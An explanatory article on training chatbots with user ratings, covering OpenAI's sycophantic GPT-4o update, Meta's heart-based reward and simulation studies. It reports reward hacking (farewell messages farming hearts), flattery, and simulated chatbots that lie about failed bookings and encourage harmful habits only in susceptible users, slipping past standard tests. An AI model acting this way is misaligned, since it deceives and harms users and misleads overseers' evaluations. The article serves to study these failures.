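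According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training uses several weighted reward signals, such as whether the model's responses are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI does not give this reward's weight or explain how it turned the ratings into rewards.

OpenAI's early assessment is that the ratings were only partly to blame. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, so it "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither post reports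 a test of the same update without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

Changes that are safe on their own can cause harm together, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.3 points more than a flattering one. A new reward based on ratings gives the flattering reply an advantage of 0.25 after weighting, and another change gives it an advantage of 0.1. The honest reply still wins by 0.05 if only the ratings reward is added, and by 0.2 if only the other change is made. With both, the flattering reply wins by 0.05.

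Memory may well have contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited undue agreement. Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in real chats.

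OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of users' positive signals, a decision it later called wrong. In such trials OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one, like Cursor's live test, partly measured the same kind of reaction that the model had been trained on.

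### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Meta published a more detailed account of a similar reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on the hearts that users can add to Meta AI's messages. They call this feedback implicit, although a heart is a deliberate judgment. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would return. If the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%. This does not show that hearts measure quality, because people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

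Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a message would get a heart, using a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, even if it was a good answer. In new conversations, the model scored a random message with a heart above a random one without a heart about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta had seen in live tests in how often users gave hearts.

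The predictor then served as a reward for a 70-billion-parameter model. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the best one, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies with "bye" |
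|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The live test assigned users at random to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages with one version to 1,097 and 1,280 with the other two. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, so that gain could be close to zero. The uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may have sent many.

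Han and colleagues summarise the 28% gain as compatible with helpfulness and safety, but the version that achieved it scored 16% lower on helpfulness than the baseline, a trade-off they acknowledge in their detailed results.

The farewells were reward hacking. People often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to get one. The version with the largest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who had typed gibberish and then "ok". Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

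A user who puts a heart on a farewell may be thanking the assistant for advice it gave five messages earlier. The reward goes to the latest reply, so the farewell gets the credit for the advice. When developers add up weighted rewards, an unhelpful reply can still score well if it has enough predicted hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scores highly for helpfulness.

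### Truth, tone and agreement

A heart on an ordinary answer can also be ambiguous, because the model gets the same reward whether the user liked the facts, the friendly tone or the agreement with their own opinion.

In Meta's experiment, the most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The predictor was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Han and colleagues therefore expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

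But a reward meant to affect only tone could also make answers less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models made more mistakes, especially when the user had stated a belief.

A model can even learn to agree from users who care only about the truth. In an invented example, every question has two possible answers, and the user suggests one of them. The user is right 90% of the time, and so is the chatbot, independently. Users approve of 60% of true replies and 40% of false ones, whether or not the reply agrees with them. The four combinations are:

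| | Share of replies | True? |
|---|---|---|
| User and chatbot both right | 81% | yes |
| User right, chatbot wrong | 9% | no |
| User wrong, chatbot right | 9% | yes |
| Both wrong | 1% | no |

The chatbot agrees with the user in the first and last rows. These replies are true 99% of the time and get approval about 60% of the time. When the chatbot disagrees, it is right only half the time and gets 50% approval. A predictor that can't check facts will therefore learn to predict about ten percentage points more approval for agreement, although no user in the example wants agreement for its own sake. A chatbot that learns from this predictor will also agree with users who are wrong.

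Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of the same effect in real data, where many of users' claims are true. They recommend checking how often the claims are valid and rebalancing the data before training. For live ratings, someone would first have to work out which users were right. Some thumbs forms ask users for a reason, which could separate complaints about tone from complaints about facts but would not reveal false answers that users believe.

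### Simulated users who can be swayed

The reward hacking in Meta's experiment was mostly harmless. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown in simulation that training on approval could produce much worse behaviour. Language models played the users and rated an eight-billion-parameter chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples, and then repeated the process with the new version.

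The experiments used four situations. In the first, people sought support for a harmful habit, such as gambling, from a chatbot that acted as a therapist. In the second, they wanted to book a trip or a table, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error. In the third, they asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they asked about politics.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful habits. It told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that selling medicine from work was only a loan. When a booking failed, it claimed success or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. It left out risks when giving advice, and it agreed with extreme political views. Similar behaviour appeared in models from another family with up to 27 billion parameters.

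At first, all the users in the therapy situation rewarded harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues then made the situation more realistic by adding users who would give such replies low ratings. Even when only 2% of users could be swayed, the chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice.

Such a small group can matter because the chatbot can give different users different replies. Suppose encouraging a bad habit earns +1 from users who can be swayed and −1 from the rest, and honest advice earns the opposite. If the chatbot gave everyone the same reply, encouragement would average −0.96 and training would suppress it. If it can recognise the 2% who can be swayed, it scores highest by encouraging them and being honest with everyone else. An imperfect clue is enough, but it has to be more than 49 times as common among these users as among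 the others for encouragement to score better than honesty.

The profiles in the experiment gave strong clues, for example that the person was gullible or depended on the chatbot. Further tests showed that the clue could also be arbitrary, such as a preference for red over blue. In one test, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to learn from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who could be swayed and 20% of conversations with other users. However, half of the users in these tests could be swayed, so the tests don't show that weak clues are enough to find such users when they are only one in fifty.

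Two remedies had mixed results:

- **Adding safety examples:** Even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. They did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. With 2% of users open to influence, those tests found no difference from the original model even without the added examples.
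- **Filtering conversations:** A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations that it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the booking situation, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which the filter found harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, including the tool that always fails and risky choices that always turn out well at first. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how common it would be. The simulated chatbot also got a score for every reply, whereas Meta's users mark one message in a thousand.

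### Evidence from real ratings

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with real users, and Williams and colleagues note that doing so would be expensive and ethically difficult. Later studies have tested parts of the argument.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found support for the assumption that some people approve of replies that may harm them. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions to the assistant. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Even the most common type of severe case, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. People who choose to rate a chat may differ from other users, and some may simply like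 to defer to an assistant.

Some users acted on false beliefs the assistant had confirmed, for instance by ending relationships or moving house. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. Waiting for the outcome before asking for a rating, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping chatbot, would not help with users who never discover the mistake.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues dispute the broader claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. In three datasets of choices between paired responses, they compared how often people preferred the more agreeable response with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable response led by 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, 8.6 among public voters in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse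 values. Much of this preference occurred where agreement was appropriate.

When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, however, the difference in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters most resemble users of a public chatbot, so this result is a reason for caution about live ratings. But the voters compared two responses, which may make flattery easier to notice than when there is only one, and the researchers did not train a model on these choices.

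Sycophancy can also have other causes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites early evidence of it in models not yet trained on human feedback, although a later test did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model as the judge during training, with no user ratings. When the judge's instructions emphasised supportiveness, the trained model agreed inappropriately 6.0 percentage points more often than when they emphasised the opposite. Removing thumbs from the training would therefore not remove every incentive to flatter.

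The later studies make the first step of Williams and colleagues' argument more credible, because they show that some real users approve of harmful replies. The GPT-4o update suggests that such approval can affect a deployed model, but OpenAI described a general change in behaviour. No one has tested whether training on real ratings would teach a model to single out susceptible people. Meta's published comparisons cover averages and types of use, so they could easily miss behaviour aimed at one user in fifty.

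### Why developers still use ratings

Unlike paid annotators, users bring problems that developers did not think of, and their ratings cost nothing extra. OpenAI still considers these ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Ratings of single replies can also train a predictor nearly as well as comparisons can. Han and colleagues kept one response from each pair in a collection and labelled it good if the annotator had preferred it and bad if not. A predictor trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two responses than one trained on the pairs. The labels came from annotators who had seen both responses, so users' heart reactions would probably be noisier.

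Meta has continued to use data from real users on a large scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight new models deployed between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement in week-long live tests, with engagement depth rising by up to 19.4%, though higher engagement does not establish that people were better off. The chatbots' rate of following instructions also rose over the project, from 59.2% to 84.8%, so learning from user traffic need not weaken other skills. The process combined this traffic with internal data and several kinds of training.

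OpenAI's two posts appear to remain its fullest public account of how it uses ratings. In the first, it said it teaches its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and would change how it collects and uses that feedback so that long-term satisfaction carries much more weight. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model if its behaviour raised concerns, even if trial users liked it.
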